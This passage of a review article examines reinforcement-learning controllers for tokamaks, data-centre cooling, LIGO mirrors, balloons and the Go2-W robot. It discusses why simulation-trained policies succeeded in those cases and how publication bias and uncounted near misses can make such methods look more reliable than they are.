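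Other researchers have learned the plasma's behaviour from past experiments instead of relying on physics alone. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to train a controller for DIII-D to avoid a disturbance that can end an experiment. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned model to shutting the plasma down, the phase in which the EXL-50U policy got worse.

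### A server floor and a gravitational-wave detector

Engineers can also learn a model from the plant they want to control. In 2018, Lazic and colleagues at Google described a controller for cooling a large data centre. They made small random changes to the cooling of a running server floor, keeping the settings within a safe range, and fitted a model to a few hours of results. The controller used this model to plan, and it cooled the floor more efficiently than the existing controllers.

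This safe exploration on real equipment worked because a small change to the cooling has a small and fairly slow effect, so operators have time to reverse it before the servers overheat. However, a few hours of data would not show how the server floor behaves on the hottest day of the year or after a fan has failed.

Buchli and colleagues went back to training in simulation for a 2025 project at LIGO, a US observatory that detects gravitational waves with laser light and suspended mirrors. The controls that hold the mirrors steady add noise of their own. The learned controller reduced this noise by a factor of more than 30 between 10 and 30 hertz. Lupu and colleagues cite the LIGO, Loon and TCV projects as examples of work on physical systems, where success has often relied on experts choosing which effects to simulate.

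### A robot on public paths

The Unitree Go2-W is a 22 kg robot with a wheel at the end of each of its four legs. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes preparing one for the Tsukuba Challenge 2025, an outdoor trial for autonomous robots in Japan. The route of about 2.8 kilometres included pavements, stairs and a park, and the robots shared the paths with ordinary pedestrians.

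In October 2025, the team steered the robot along the route by remote control, while the manufacturer's software moved its legs and wheels. The robot stopped after 1.4 kilometres, when one hip motor reached 86 °C. On a second drive the next day, it overheated after 26 minutes.

The motor data showed that with all four wheels on the ground, the legs gradually spread outwards and the hip motors worked harder and harder against the robot's weight. Lifting a foot lets the leg return to its original position. The team therefore trained a new policy in simulation, rewarding it for sharing the load evenly between the legs and moving smoothly. This policy lifted each foot about twice a second while the wheels kept driving.

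Both controllers ran on the same outdoor course at 1 metre a second, with an air temperature of about 28 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. With the learned policy, the temperature levelled off near 60 °C after about 40 minutes, and the robot ran for 51 minutes without overheating. Each controller had only one run, but the torque measurements support the explanation that the new gait moved load from the hips to joints that cool more easily. The average squared torque, which largely determines heating, fell by about 60% in the hips, while the total for all the joints rose by 15%.

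An earlier policy that the team had trained with reinforcement learning for rough ground also overheated the hips, because the simulator did not model heat and nothing in the training penalized it. The engineers discovered the overheating on the real robot and then changed the reward. They still used the earlier policy on stairs, which the cooler gait could not climb reliably.

In December, the robot completed the whole route in all six attempts, with no motor above 68 °C. Cooler air helped, at 7 to 13 °C compared with 25 to 27 °C in October. With only six attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

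People had to intervene in two of the six runs. In one, an operator removed a traffic cone blocking the way. In the other, the robot had to move into the opposite lane to pass a parked truck, where approaching drivers could not see it. The operator pressed the emergency stop because a vehicle was coming. On the final run, the robot's wheels got tangled with another robot's. The motors kept pushing until it came free, and their temperature rose sharply.

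### Why these policies worked

One explanation is that all these teams had unusual advantages, such as well-understood physics, recorded data, separate protection or slow machines. The table compares five of the cases.

| Machine | Physics in the model | Real data | Protection outside the policy | Time in which trouble develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loon balloons | Buoyancy and drift | Recorded winds | Safety layer | Minutes to hours |
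| TCV | Magnetic forces, without heat transport | Parameter ranges, delays and noise from earlier experiments | Conventional controller until the handover | Milliseconds |
| EXL-50U | Magnetic forces and electrical circuits | Recorded experiments | Ordinary controller before and after the test period | Milliseconds |
| Data-centre cooling | Model fitted to data | Hours of small changes to the plant | Limits on the settings | Minutes |
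| Go2-W | Movement and contact, without heat | Motor temperatures and torques from test drives | Temperature cutoff, operator with a stop button | Under a second for a fall, half an hour for overheating |

Slow dynamics can't be the general explanation, because a tokamak plasma can escape in milliseconds. A complete simulation of the physics can't be either, because the TCV simulator left out heat transport and the Go2-W simulator left out the overheating that had stopped the real robot.

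Separate protection could have limited the damage from a mistake, but it does not explain why the policies performed well. A safety layer can make a poor policy look good only if it intervenes often. At TCV, the conventional controller had handed over control of the coils before the network's test began. For the balloons, the simulated power violations suggest that it is worth checking how often the safety layer intervened.

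In all five cases, the teams used real data to decide what to vary in the simulator, to correct its output or to find a danger it did not contain. The use of real data is the explanation that best fits these successes, but successes alone can't confirm it. If many failed projects also had recorded data, having it would be a poor predictor of success.

Changes within single projects are more informative. On DIII-D, the machine and the learning algorithm stayed the same, and control improved after the team trained with measured profiles. On EXL-50U, the same policy got worse within a tenth of a second when the plasma changed. Both results suggest a policy works well while real conditions resemble those it was trained for. Simulation can therefore be enough when engineers can measure the uncertain quantities and the machine stays within the measured range. The tokamak teams could arrange this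 because they chose when each experiment started and when the policy took control. Engineers can't schedule the events a delivery robot encounters, such as a child running in front of it.

These results also concern performance more than safety. Keeping a plasma within a centimetre of its target is strong evidence of accurate control, which matters for safety because poor control can damage a tokamak. But none of these reports estimates how often the learned controller would cause damage over a year of use.

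### What case reports leave out

Failed projects are less likely to be published, so published results can make a method look more reliable than it is. Suppose 40 teams try a simulator-trained policy on a new machine and it works for ten of them. If all ten successful teams publish but only three of the other 30 do, the method will seem to work 77% of the time, although its true success rate is 25%.

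Some field reports include failures. *Skysail* (2026) describes balloons that hang a sail on a tether to change altitude. Of 42 launches between August 2023 and August 2025, 28 failed to produce a working sail, which records of the 14 successful flights alone would not show. The report attributes ten of the failures to deployment, five to the tether or its attachment, five to the balloon, seven to control, electronics or communications, and one to launch damage.

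Failures are easier to count in simulation, where they are harmless. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, simulated the start of an experiment on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, with 1,024 different targets. The policy formed the desired type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end in 58%. For the highest plasma currents, it did so in only 28%. Ten well-chosen experiments on the real machine could all succeed without revealing this weakness.

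Xing and colleagues judge their policy only while it was in control, and exclude the large plasma movements that followed. This is reasonable for a first test, but it can miss problems, because a policy can leave a machine in a state that is hard for the next controller to handle. The ten periods of 0.2 seconds also add up to only two seconds of operation.

Near misses are even easier to overlook. Matsuzawa and colleagues describe the collision between the two robots, but their table of interventions lists "None" for that run because nobody had to help. Counting only interventions would miss the one physical contact the paper reports in about 17 kilometres of autonomous travel. If the robot had hit a person's leg instead, motors that kept pushing would have been dangerous.

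Field conditions also make comparisons difficult. On EXL-50U, the learned policy used less voltage than the ordinary controller in all seven experiments that the team compared. If the controllers were equally good, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the learned policy always ran after the ordinary controller, so a steady change in the plasma could have produced the same result. Reversing the order in half the experiments would have helped distinguish the two explanations.
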